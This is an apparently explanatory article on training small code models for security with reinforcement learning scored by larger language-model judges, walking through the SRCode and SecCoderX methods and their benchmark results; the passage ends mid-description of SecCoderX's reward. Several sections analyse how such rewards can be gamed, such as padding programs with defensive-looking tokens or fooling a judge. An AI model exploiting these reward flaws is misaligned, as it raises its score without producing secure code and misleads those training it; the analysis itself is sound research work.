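# Scoring a small code model's outputs for security with a larger model: how the reward works and how it fails

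## Why security training needs a scorer, and how a larger model came to be one

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring what it writes and making the high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers use it to train small code models to write safer programs, which requires a scorer that can read a program and rate how secure it is. The scorer can be a larger language model, or a smaller one trained on the larger model's reasoning.

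The *student* is the model being trained (papers usually call it the policy). The *teacher* is the larger model that supplies the scores or the reasoning behind them. A *judge* is any language model, large or small, that gives a verdict on an output, so a teacher that scores programs is also a judge. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase.

### What the score has to catch

A vulnerability, as NIST (the US standards institute) defines it, is a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to cause harm. The Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, is the standard numbered list of the types of weakness that lead to vulnerabilities. The non-profit organisation MITRE maintains it, and version 5.0, which came out on 28 October 2026, has 956 weaknesses according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Here is one of them in C:

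```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    return array[index];
}
```

The function returns whichever element the caller requests, and C does not check that the element exists. If the array holds ten numbers and the caller requests number 5,000, the program reads whatever is at that position in memory. This is an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), which SecurityWeek reports is in the top ten of MITRE's 2025 list of dangerous weaknesses. The read may return cryptographic keys or crash the program. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, was an out-of-bounds read.

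The example in MITRE's *CWE-125* entry is subtler. Its check, `index < len`, stops an index past the end of the array but lets a negative one through, so the program reads memory in front of the array. The repair, `index >= 0 && index < len`, tests both ends. The example has a second flaw, which the commentary does not mention. When an index fails the check, the error branch prints `array[index]`, which is the read the check was meant to prevent. More generally, Quan, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* that vulnerabilities rarely come from a single wrong token (a word or piece of a word), and more often from missing logic or a condition that is too weak.

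Functional tests tend to miss security flaws such as a missing bounds check. They run a program on an ordinary input and compare the result with the expected one. If the input requests the fourth element of a ten-element array, the unchecked function and the safe one return the same number. The two behave differently only when the index is out of range, and a tester has to be thinking about attackers to try such an index.

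*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs that the model Kimi-2.6 wrote to reassemble network data from fragments. All three passed the full public test suite, but 22 of the 25 conclusive attacks on them succeeded. The programs sorted the fragments and joined them without checking for overlaps, although the protocol notes in the task listed the overlap rule.

The gap between working code and secure code is wide even for the strongest models. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six frontier coding agents 450 programming tasks drawn from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions never mentioned security, and hidden tests attacked the finished code. The agents produced working code on 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of tasks where the code both worked and withstood the attacks, at 25.1%.

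Code is commonly rewarded for passing its tests, but a student gets the same reward for both versions of `get_value`, so training does not favour the check. Better general coding ability does not seem to solve the problem either. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found Gemini 3 Pro well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at writing code that works, but with a disappointing gain in security. Pressure to pass tests may even make code less secure. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, attacks on MiniMax-2.5's HTTP programs succeeded 25% of the time when the model had no tests, and 42% when it could repair its code until the tests passed. This is at most a hint, because the result covers one model on one protocol, no training was involved, and the rate was again 25% in another of the study's conditions.

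So the reward needs a security term, but it must also measure whether the code works, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. Builders therefore add the two scores together. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) defines the reward as R = αR_func + βR_sec, where α and β set how much each part counts. The security part uses Bandit, a static analyser, which looks for weaknesses in code without running it. Bandit flagged nothing in the paper's small evaluation, so it is unclear how much the security term achieved.

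### One round of training

A round starts with a prompt, such as a request for a C function that returns the array element at a given index. The student writes several programs in reply, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A scorer gives each program a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the student so that the tokens of well-scored programs become a little more probable and those of badly scored programs a little less. The next round does the same with new prompts. The student gets only the rewards and never a correct answer to copy.

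Most of this training uses one of two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, in which a second network estimates how much reward the student will receive. The *advantage* is the reward the student actually received minus that estimate. The update makes the student's choices more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO also limits the size of each step. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and removes the incentive to move the ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a token had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage, the update gains nothing by pushing it above 12%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result scored 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

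GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the second network. That network is typically about as large as the student, so the saving in memory and computation is substantial. In its place GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt (64 in the original work, on mathematics problems) and compares each with the others. The advantage of output i is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

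where r_i is its reward. Suppose the student writes four versions of the array function. Program A checks both ends, program B checks only the upper end, as in MITRE's example, and programs C and D check nothing. An accurate judge gives them 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation, dividing by the group size as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out, is √0.1875, or about 0.43. Program A therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 ≈ +1.73, and the other three have −0.25 / 0.43 ≈ −0.58 each.

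In this basic form, every token of a program receives the program's advantage. Training therefore makes the half-right check in program B less likely along with the rest of B, and does the same to the harmless lines in C and D. SRCode, the method of Quan and colleagues, addresses this by rewarding individual tokens. Advantages also depend only on differences within the group, so if all four programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to lopsided groups, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. A lone secure program among four gets +1.73, while two secure programs among four would get +1 each.

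### Where the score can come from

The security score could come from a static analyser, security tests, people or a language model. A static analyser gives repeatable results but finds only what its rules describe. According to figures in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), the analyser CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of code samples from GitHub Copilot, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

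Security tests attack the running program and check the result. They give the most convincing evidence of whether code is secure, but they also take the most work to write. For the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, five security experts, helped by an AI agent, rewrote the tests for 226 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Many of the existing tests inspected the source text, and a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comments. The finished benchmark has 150 scenarios, but training can need far more. SecCoderX, the training method in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), uses 24,000 prompts.

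People could review any of those programs, but only slowly, and eight samples for each of 24,000 prompts would require 192,000 security reviews in a single pass. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Their tasks were summaries and chat replies, which people can judge without security expertise.

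In principle, a language model avoids all of these obstacles. It can read a lone function, whereas many static analysers require code that compiles, and it needs no test suite. The same model can also look for a memory error in C and an injection flaw in JavaScript. SecCoderX, for example, uses one judge for prompts that span 24 CWE categories and five programming languages.

A larger model's score does not prove that code is secure. SecCoderX uses such scores in training, but the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which has the same first author, Tianyi Wu, does not use a language model as a grader, partly because such judges can be fooled. These choices are consistent because training needs an enormous number of scores and can tolerate some bad ones, while a benchmark needs comparatively few but must get them right. The hard part is determining how many bad scores training can tolerate, and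 of what kind.

### Three jobs for a teacher

Using one model's verdicts to train another began with chat assistants. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (December 2022) had a language model compare pairs of replies against a short list of written principles. They trained a second model on those preferences and on human judgements of helpfulness, then used its score as the reward, so no human had to label which replies were harmful.

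Lee and colleagues later tried leaving out the intermediate model. They had a language model rate each reply from 1 to 10 during training and used the rescaled rating as the reward. Human raters preferred the resulting summaries to those from the two-step method 60% of the time when both methods used labelling models of the same size.

In security work a teacher can do three different jobs, and a single project may use it for more than one.

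A larger model can write training examples. Quan and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 repair real vulnerable functions, then trained the student on the flawed and repaired code before starting reinforcement learning. A bad repair also does harm, but the repairs are saved in a file, so someone can find it before training. Quan and colleagues ran CodeQL over the repairs and audited a sample by hand.

A larger model can score the student's own programs during training. SRCode uses Qwen3-Coder-480B, which has 480 billion parameters, to score students with about 3 to 7 billion. Nobody can check these scores in advance, because the programs do not exist until the student writes them. The scores also change the student, so a scoring mistake can alter the programs that the larger model scores next.

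A larger model can also train a smaller judge, which then does the scoring. For SecCoderX, GPT-4.1 wrote out its reasoning about labeled code samples, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned to reason the same way. A judge that size is small enough to run on thousands of programs per training step. But the larger model never evaluates the code model's own outputs, and the judge can become what Lee and colleagues call "stale" as training moves the code model's outputs away from those the judge learned from.

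### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

A security judge can pass insecure code or fail secure code. These errors are usually called "false positives" and "false negatives", but the terms cause confusion because security judging belongs to two literatures that use them in opposite senses. In vulnerability detection, a positive is an alarm, so a false negative is a vulnerability that the detector missed. Wu and colleagues use the term this way when they criticise static analysers. In work on rewards, a positive is a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty scoring, therefore defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response. "False accept" and "false reject" mean the same thing in both literatures.

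| What the judge does | Detection papers | Reward papers | Unambiguous name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores insecure (or wrong) code as good | False negative | False positive | False accept |
| Scores secure (or correct) code as bad | False positive | False negative | False reject |

The four array functions show why the direction of the judge's error matters. Suppose the judge accepts program B because of its upper-end check. The rewards become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update now reinforces B's incomplete check as much as A's complete one, and A's advantage drops from 1.73 to 1. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly rejects A. All four rewards and advantages are then 0, so the prompt contributes nothing to the update. A false reject can also do harm. If the student had written two secure programs and the judge rejected one of them, the update would have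 made that program less likely, along with the insecure ones.

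## A teacher that marks secure tokens: the SRCode method step by step

When each program got a single score, training made program B's half-right check less likely along with the rest of the program. SRCode tries to avoid this by having a teacher model mark which parts of a program are secure. Quan and colleagues published the method in February 2026. Their teacher is Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, and their main student is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model about a seventieth of the size.

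### Before the teacher scores anything

The student first goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce written answers. The training data comes from PrimeVul+, which Quan and colleagues built from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerable and harmless functions. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) introduced PrimeVul as a more realistic test of whether models can find vulnerabilities. Quan's team took 3,289 samples from 14 CWE categories and made 2,500 tasks of increasing difficulty: deciding whether a function is vulnerable, repairing a function, and writing a secure function from a description. Fine-tuning uses the detection and repair tasks. The writing tasks are for reinforcement learning, in which the teacher guides the student.

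One of the writing prompts is for a function from the PHP source code that looks up the status of a network socket. The prompt labels the task CWE-918, or server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address the attacker chose. It also includes a description of the function's logic, such as returning −1 if either of two pointers is NULL, so the student only has to implement these checks, not think of them. That makes the task easier than those in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, whose instructions never mention security.

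The label in this prompt is also odd, since checking for NULL pointers has little to do with request forgery. The mismatch could matter later, because the teacher receives the same prompt and is told to treat the weakness described there as the most serious one.

### The audit prompt

Once the student has written a program, the teacher receives a fixed prompt with the student's instructions and code filled in. The prompt assigns the teacher the role of a C/C++ security auditor and sets four steps:

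1. Check whether the code lacks any header files it needs. (A C program includes headers, such as `string.h`, in order to use functions defined elsewhere.)
2. Decide whether the code contains any CWE weakness, especially one that the original prompt describes.
3. List the tokens that belong to secure implementations, such as safe functions, correct headers and defensive checks.
4. Choose a penalty between some minimum and zero, based on the severity of the vulnerabilities and on missing headers. The penalty is zero if the code has no vulnerabilities.

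The teacher is not allowed to explain its answers. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* lists the teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B, as a model that does not reason before answering, so it has to judge the program without first working through it in writing. This keeps the audit fast, but a person who doubts a verdict has no reasoning to inspect.

It is strange for a security score to penalize missing headers, and for step 3 to sometimes reward correct ones. A missing header is a functional fault that often stops a program from compiling, and a program that doesn't compile is not a security risk. The student may therefore be learning partly to write complete files. Step 4 is also inconsistent about a program that lacks a header but has no vulnerability, because it penalizes missing headers but sets the penalty to zero when there are no vulnerabilities. Under the reward formula, the penalty in this case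 is zero.

### From the audit to a reward

The program is a sequence of L tokens, and T is the set of tokens that the teacher listed in step 3. Each token t_j receives three amounts. The token reward is

r⁺_j = α if t_j is in T, and 0 otherwise (equation 1)

where α is a fixed positive number. The penalty is

r⁻_j = r_global / L if the program is vulnerable, and 0 otherwise (equation 2)

where r_global is the negative number from step 4. The total is

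r_j = r_orig,j + r⁻_j + r⁺_j (equation 3)

The term r_orig comes from a separate reward model, which Quan and colleagues say very little about. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, but they do not describe its training data. Their appendix mentions "instance-level security rewards" in the runs without token rewards, which suggests that this model also scores whole programs for security. If so, both this model and the 480-billion-parameter teacher score the student's code for security.

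SRCode rewards individual tokens but applies the penalty to the whole program. It rewards single tokens because the security of a long program can depend on very few of them. If all tokens shared one score, the few in a bounds check would count no more than the hundreds around them.

The same reasoning does not apply to penalties, because most vulnerabilities come from something missing. In the unchecked version of `get_value`, no single token is clearly at fault, since the line `return array[index]` is also in the secure version. Quan and colleagues therefore spread the penalty evenly across the tokens, which makes the whole vulnerable program less likely. They also expect that penalising single tokens would make training noisier.

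This division makes sense when the vulnerability is an omission. It works less well when the problem is one wrong call, such as a call to a C function that copies text without a length limit. A teacher could identify the offending token in that case, but SRCode has no way to use that information.

### From rewards to an update

A student writes its program from left to right, so an early token can make a later check possible. The training algorithm has to decide how much of the check's reward the early token deserves. SRCode uses generalized advantage estimation, a common way of doing this in PPO. The value network (the second network in PPO) estimates V(s_j), the reward still to come after the prompt and the first j tokens. Each token then has a prediction error:

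δ_j = r_j + γV(s_{j+1}) − V(s_j)

This is the token's own reward plus the change in the forecast. The advantage adds up the errors from this token onwards, with less weight on the more distant ones:

A_j = δ_j + γλδ_{j+1} + (γλ)²δ_{j+2} + …

Both γ and λ lie between 0 and 1, and the forecast at the end of the program is zero. Quan and colleagues do not give the values they used. As an illustration, if γ = 1, λ = 0.95 and a new value network predicts zero everywhere, a marked token with a reward of 0.2 gets an advantage of 0.2 from that reward. The token ten places earlier gets about 0.12, the one fifty places earlier gets about 0.015, and tokens after the marked one get nothing.

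"Token-level" describes where the reward enters. Credit then spreads backwards over the code that led up to that point, which is reasonable because the student must write an `if` before it can write the condition. As the value network improves, it begins to predict the checks, and credit shifts to the choices that made them more likely than expected.

PPO then updates the student with these advantages, using its usual clipping to limit the size of each step. Quan's team acknowledge that clipping can cut off part of the update for a security token with a large advantage, which reduces the influence of the tokens the method is meant to emphasize. They believe this happens mainly in extreme cases.

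All training and evaluation in the SRCode paper took about 60 GPU-hours on two H100 chips with 80 GB of memory each. That figure presumably excludes running the teacher, because its 480 billion parameters would take up 240 GB even at four bits each, more than the two chips' combined 160 GB.

### How the amounts add up

Quan and colleagues set both α and the upper bound of the negative reward to 0.2. Suppose a vulnerable program has 200 tokens and the teacher marks five of them as secure. Those marks add 5 × 0.2 = 1.0 to the reward. The largest penalty is 0.2 for the whole program, or 0.001 per token. Leaving aside the separate reward model, the program's total is still +0.8 after that penalty, even though the teacher correctly classified it as vulnerable.

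This calculation assumes that the bound applies to r_global, the penalty for the whole program, but the description is unclear on that point. If the bound applied to each token's share, the total penalty could reach 200 × 0.2 = 40, and the marks would have little effect. The whole-program reading seems more likely to me, but only because the audit prompt has the teacher pick one number for the entire program.

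PPO compares the reward with the value network's prediction, so a positive total does not always reinforce the program. If similar programs usually earn 1.2, training makes a program that earns 0.8 less likely. How programs rank against each other matters more. One extra marked token adds 0.2, which cancels the largest possible penalty. A secure 200-token program with three marks earns 0.6, so it ranks below the vulnerable program with five marks, which earns 0.8.

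The ranking often comes out right all the same. Here is program B, with its check of the upper end only:

```c
int get_value(int *array, int len, int index) {
    if (index < len) {
        return array[index];
    }
    return -1;
}
```

Suppose the teacher marks the three tokens of B's condition, `index`, `<` and `len`. They earn B 0.6, which the full penalty reduces to 0.4. Program A's condition also includes `index >= 0 &&`, so it has seven tokens and earns 1.4 with no penalty. The versions without any check get −0.2. These scores order the programs better than a whole-program judge's 1, 0, 0, 0, because they reward the model for keeping B's half of the check and for adding the other half.

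The reward may reach tokens outside the check, because the teacher returns a list of token strings without their positions, and equation 1 only tests whether a token is in the list. Taken literally, the equation rewards every occurrence of `index` in program B, including the one in `array[index]`, which is the dangerous read. If the tokenizer keeps each name as one token and spacing makes no difference, B has six matches instead of three, and its token rewards double from 0.6 to 1.2, with half of the total going to tokens outside the check. Quan and colleagues do not describe how they matched the strings to the program, so their training code may be more precise than the equation.

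Every marked token also receives the same reward, whether it belongs to a decisive bounds check or a routine header. Equation 2 divides the penalty by the program's length but not the token rewards, so a longer program with more defensive-looking code can receive a higher total. This makes reward hacking possible, which means raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure.

### What the training achieved

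The main evidence comes from three benchmarks. *CWEval* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) has 119 tasks, and each program must pass tests with both ordinary and malicious inputs. CodeLMSec measures the share of valid programs in which CodeQL finds no vulnerability. CodeQL also screened the repairs in PrimeVul+. The part of CyberSecEval that Quan and colleagues used measures the share of test items with no detected vulnerability. CodeLMSec and CyberSecEval do not check whether the code works.

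The table gives the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student's results, as percentages, with different parts of the method switched on. The task counts are calculated from those percentages.

| Training | CWEval, C/C++ | Tasks passed, of 52 | CodeLMSec | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.9 | 15 | 75.9 | 61.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 32.7 | 17 | 85.9 | 68.8 |
| PPO only, no token rewards | 26.9 | 14 | 84.5 | 65.8 |
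| Fine-tuning and PPO, no token rewards | 30.8 | 16 | 83.9 | 66.8 |
| PPO with token rewards, no fine-tuning | 34.6 | 18 | 86.7 | 67.3 |
| Full method | 38.5 | 20 | 88.7 | 74.8 |

CWEval has 52 tasks, with 21 in C++, 20 in C and 11 more on memory errors in C. All six scores in the column match a whole number of tasks, apart from a rounding error in the base model's score (15/52 is 28.846%, which rounds to 28.8). Quan and colleagues write in one place that they averaged 64 samples, but their formula for this score counts only the first program for each task. The whole numbers fit the formula, whereas averages over 64 samples would be very unlikely to match a whole number of tasks for all six scores.

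The gain from 28.9% to 38.5% is therefore five tasks, with one program per task. In the most favourable case, the full method solved five tasks that the base model failed and failed none that the base model solved. A two-sided sign test then gives p = 0.06, meaning that if two equally good models differed on five tasks, all five would favour the same model about 6% of the time. The full method solved three more tasks than fine-tuning alone, a difference that chance could easily produce. A second run of the same model might also pass a different number of tasks.

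The other two benchmarks show larger gains, but only part of them comes from the teacher. Fine-tuning, which happens before the teacher scores any programs, accounts for 10.0 of the 12.8 points on CodeLMSec and 6.9 of the 12.9 on CyberSecEval. These shares are uncertain because the main results table lists slightly different scores for the fine-tuned model, 86.0 and 70.3. With those figures, the rest of the training adds 4.5 points on CyberSecEval instead of 6.0. The repair examples also matter a good deal. When Quan's team removed them from the curriculum, the finished student's CodeLMSec score fell to 83.2%, slightly below its score without token rewards.

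The best evidence for the teacher is the comparison between PPO with its token rewards and PPO without them. Without them, reinforcement learning made the fine-tuned student slightly worse on all three benchmarks. With them, it made the student better, and the difference between the two versions is four CWEval tasks, 4.8 points on CodeLMSec and 8.0 on CyberSecEval. The students that skipped fine-tuning also did better on every benchmark with token rewards than without. None of these differences is conclusive alone, and there seems to have been one training run per setting, but it is encouraging that students did better with token rewards in all six comparisons.

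Of the three benchmarks, CodeLMSec deserves the least weight. Plain PPO scored slightly higher on it without fine-tuning (84.5%) than with fine-tuning (83.9%). Quan and colleagues attribute this to the student writing more conservative code in response to adversarial prompts, and they caution that the higher score does not imply more secure code in real use. This explanation is plausible, but it could also account for some of the other gains on CodeLMSec, including those of the full method. PurpCode, a rival 14-billion-parameter model, scored higher on CodeLMSec than SRCode, at 89.2%, but passed only 13 of the 52 CWEval tasks.

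Results for other students vary. The 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder went from 13 CWEval tasks to 17 and from 57.4% to 86.7% on CodeLMSec, although fine-tuning alone had already brought it to 16 tasks and 82.5%. The smallest student, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, gained one CWEval task. The main student's score on CWEval's Python tasks rose from 45.0% to 54.2%, which may mean that what it learned from C and C++ carries over to Python. It is hard to tell how many more tasks it solved, because the benchmark has 25 Python tasks and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of them.

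The training did not reduce ordinary coding ability. On HumanEval Pro, where a model has to reuse its own solution to solve a harder problem, the main student improved from 65.9% to 69.5%. Its score on the similar MBPP Pro stayed at 64.8%. These results rule out the crudest way to raise a security score, writing programs that do very little.

### The out-of-bounds example

Quan and colleagues illustrate what token rewards add by comparing two answers to a CWEval task on out-of-bounds reads. The task is to write a function that takes an array index as text and uses it safely. The function must return −1 if the text is not a number or the index is negative or past the end of the array, and it must not shut down the program.

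Both students' code checks for all three problems. The conditions contain the same comparisons, `index < 0` and `index >= size`, apart from a type conversion in one of them, so neither version reads outside the array. When a check finds a problem, the code from the student trained with plain PPO prints an error message and calls `exit()`, which ends the whole program, while the code from the student trained with token rewards returns −1.

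Calling `exit()` is a security weakness if the function is part of a server, because anyone who can send a bad index can take the server down. It also breaks an explicit instruction in the task, so it would be a mistake even without an attacker. The example shows a student following its instructions more closely, but it is weak evidence that token rewards teach bounds checks, since the plain PPO student wrote the same check. A teacher auditing the two programs would have good reason to mark the same comparisons in both.

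### What remains untested about the teacher

In the experiments, token rewards and the vulnerability penalty are always on or off together. Switching them off also removes the 480-billion-parameter teacher, leaving only the separate reward model. The improvement could therefore come from the token marks, the penalty, or the addition of a second, much larger judge. Isolating the effect of the token marks would require training another student with the same teacher's verdict given as a single score for the whole program, then comparing the results. Quan and colleagues do not report such a run, or one with a different value of α.

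They also do not measure how often the teacher is right. They could have tested this by having the teacher audit the vulnerable functions in PrimeVul+ and their paired repairs. They do not try a second teacher, which would have shown whether a weaker teacher produces a weaker student. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that the teacher's security knowledge and reasoning ability constrain the quality of the training, and they leave reducing this dependence to future work.

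Indirect evidence from other studies gives some reason to doubt the teacher. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* had the same model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, write code for CWEval. It was clearly the least secure of the three large Qwen models tested on six of the 16 types of weakness examined most closely, and its successor did better on all six. A teacher that often leaves out a certain check may also fail to notice when a student leaves it out, although writing code and auditing it are different skills, and a model may well recognise a flaw that it would have written itself.

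*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, because it tests a later model from the same series as an auditor. The test used pairs of nearly identical functions from PrimeVul, one vulnerable and one harmless. The model labelled 48.33% of the functions correctly, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. It got both functions right in only 0.88% of the pairs, and in 94% it gave the two the same label. Higher is better on the paired measure, although the report presents the 0.88% as a strength. If the SRCode teacher is similar, its verdict on whether a program is vulnerable may carry little information about small differences like the one between programs A and B.

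The rewards still seem to have helped, and the marks may explain most of the benefit. Recognising a bounds check that is present is easier than noticing that one is missing, and if the penalty is capped at 0.2 per program, a few marks outweigh the verdict. SRCode would then depend less on the teacher's ability to find vulnerabilities than its description suggests, and more on whether the student's checks are the right ones.

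## A smaller judge trained on a teacher's reasoning: the SecCoderX method

SRCode's teacher audits every program the student writes. SecCoderX, which Wu and colleagues published the same month, uses a large model only before the student's training begins. GPT-4.1 audits labelled code samples, and the open-weight model Qwen3-8B learns from these audits. Qwen3-8B then scores the student's programs during training.

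### The teacher's written audits

The samples come from PrimeVul and from CrossVul, a similar collection that covers more programming languages. Together they supply 37,000 samples in nine languages and 144 CWE categories. GPT-4.1 receives each sample with instructions to work in three steps:

1. Understand: summarise what the code is for and how its parts interact.
2. Speculate: list every CWE weakness that could plausibly occur, and the functions where it might be.
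3. Analyse: inspect those functions one by one and state whether each weakness is present.

The same prompt includes the true label and the CWE, an instruction not to refer to them, and an output template with the correct verdict already filled in. GPT-4.1 is therefore very unlikely to end on the wrong verdict, but it may write a plausible argument for a conclusion it would not have reached on its own.

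Some evidence suggests that showing the teacher the answer is a bad way to produce reasoning. In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained two vulnerability detectors for C and C++ from the same 4-billion-parameter model. One learned from reasoning that a teacher wrote with the answer in view, and the other from reasoning that the teacher wrote unaided, after a judge had removed the attempts that missed the true cause. On a test where a detector had to judge both the vulnerable and the patched function in each pair correctly, the one trained on unaided reasoning scored about three times as high. The other often named vulnerabilities that were not in the code, apparently because its training examples drew on facts that no one could have found by reading the code.

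*VULPO* (2025), another method for training detectors, also filters the teacher's reasoning. It keeps an analysis only if a judge model finds the analysis consistent with the published description of the vulnerability and the patch's commit message. Wu and colleagues report no such filter.

SecCoderX may suffer less from this problem than Li and colleagues' detector did, because its teacher, GPT-4.1, had fewer facts to leak. GPT-4.1 saw only the verdict and the general type of weakness, while Li and colleagues also gave their teacher the patch itself and the CVE description (the public record of that particular vulnerability). Training on the answers alone, without the reasoning, also improved Li and colleagues' detector by 37% but made Qwen3-8B worse.

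### Practice against true labels

After learning to imitate the audits, the judge trains with GRPO on R2Vul, a dataset that spans 265 CWE categories. It generates ten responses for each sample, and each response gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This stage does not use GPT-4.1, so it can correct any patterns the judge copied from GPT-4.1 that lead to wrong verdicts on these samples.

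The judge's prompt also names one CWE to check for, although the judge must look for other weaknesses too. Wu's team call this CWE-conditioning. For the `get_value` function, a prompt that names CWE-125 points the judge towards the array index. The relevant CWE is known during the student's training because each coding task is built around a particular weakness.

The judge was tested on four sets of labelled code, and the table gives percentages averaged over the four sets. Precision is the share of samples the judge flags as vulnerable that really are. Recall is the share of vulnerable samples that it flags, so the false accept rate is 100 minus recall. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

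| Version of the judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.87 | 55.65 | 57.71 |
| Fine-tuned on verdicts only | 62.10 | 49.27 | 53.75 |
| Fine-tuned with reasoning | 64.25 | 62.92 | 62.61 |
| Full training, no CWE named | 53.97 | 78.84 | 63.98 |
| Full training, CWE named | 59.37 | 81.20 | 67.90 |

The practice stage made the judge much more likely to flag code as vulnerable. The finished judge misses 19% of vulnerable samples, down from 37% for the version fine-tuned on reasoning, but 41% of its alarms are false, up from 36%.

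The benefit of naming the CWE is less certain than it looks from the table. For the version without the hint, the detailed results list identical precision, recall and F1 on two different test sets, SVEN (2,222 samples) and R2Vul (1,838 samples). One of the two rows is probably a copying error, and the average of 63.98 includes it. On the other two test sets, the hint added about 2 and 4 points of F1, so it seems to help.

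F1 can also be high for a judge that flags too much code. If half the samples are vulnerable, a judge that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7, and the finished judge's average is barely higher. Its results are especially weak on PrimeVul. Assuming that half of those 870 test functions are vulnerable, as in PrimeVul's paired test set, Qwen3-8B flagged about 35% of both the vulnerable and the harmless functions before training, and the finished judge flags about 80% of both. Its F1 on PrimeVul rose from 41 to 62 without it getting better at telling the two kinds apart. R2Vul is the only test set where precision rose noticeably along with recall, and the judge was trained on code from that dataset.

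Another drawback of rewarding the verdict alone is that a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound analysis. Li and colleagues found that a detector trained this way ended up worse than it started when they counted a detection only if the detector also explained the cause correctly. The F1 scores above count only verdicts, so the same kind of training could improve them while lowering the score on Li and colleagues' measure.

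### A correct verdict with a wrong explanation

To show the effect of training, Wu and colleagues compare two analyses of a vulnerable function from the machine-learning library TensorFlow. The flaw is an out-of-bounds write, in which the program overwrites memory it should not touch. The untrained Qwen3-8B writes several rambling pages and classifies the function as safe. The trained judge follows the three steps in order and classifies it as vulnerable, which matches the label.

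But the trained judge's explanation is wrong. It states that the function writes to `per_batch_counts[batch][value]` before checking that `batch` is below the upper limit, when the check actually comes first. The real flaw is probably that the function doesn't check for a negative `batch`. Program B had the same gap, since it tested only the upper end of the array.

One example cannot show how common this is. In a sample of answers examined by Li and colleagues, an untrained Qwen3-4B correctly flagged 138 vulnerable functions. It named a matching CWE for only 16, and for nine of those it gave a cause unrelated to the real one. SecCoderX's judge is larger and trained, and it doesn't have to guess the CWE because of the hint, but the hint does not include the cause.

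The student never receives the judge's explanation, so a wrong one does no direct harm, but it can keep the student from getting credit for fixing the flaw. For example, a judge may flag a write because it missed the check that precedes the write, when the real flaw is that the check doesn't test for negative numbers. The judge may then still flag the write after the student adds that test.

### Coding tasks made from vulnerable code

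The student needs tasks on which it is likely to make security mistakes. Wu and colleagues create these tasks in two steps from the vulnerable functions in existing detection datasets.

First, a large model reads a vulnerable function and generates ideas for software projects in which a developer might have written something similar. It generates ten projects per function for rarer CWE categories and five for common ones. For example, one C function reads a default directory from a server's configuration. It is labeled CWE-59, or link following, in which a program opens what looks like a permitted file but is a link to somewhere else. The projects the model generated from this function include a tool that runs automated software builds, a deployment tool, and an audio program that loads plugins from folders the user chooses.

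Next, the large model turns each project into a coding task that is likely to lead to the same weakness. The task must not mention the weakness or ask for unsafe code, and its language is usually chosen at random from C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python. The build tool became a Python task to create a directory for build results at a user-supplied path and make sure it lies inside the workspace. A student whose code only checks the path for `../` would miss a link inside the workspace that leads out of it.

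The judge sees the CWE attached to each of the roughly 24,000 tasks, while the student sees only the task. How much this hint helps depends on how well the weakness matches the task, which varies. For example, the audio program's task is to take a list of paths and return the ones that are existing directories, and it is not obvious how a secure answer would handle links.

### The reward

Before training, the student answers every task once, always choosing its most probable next token. These answers become the reference programs. Wu and colleagues drop tasks where the reference has fewer than five lines. The reward for a new program is then

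r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul × r_len × (1 + r_ast)

and its parts are as follows:

- r_fmt is 1 if the answer is in a properly marked code block, and 0 otherwise.
- r_vul is 2 if the judge finds the program secure, and 0 if it finds a vulnerability.
- r_len compares the program's length with the reference. It is 1 for a normal length, −0.5 for a program 40% shorter and −2 for one that is nearly empty.
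- r_ast, between 0 and 1, measures how much of the reference's structure the new program keeps. It comes from the two syntax trees, which are diagrams of how each program's statements and expressions nest. The score is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the new program, ignoring names.

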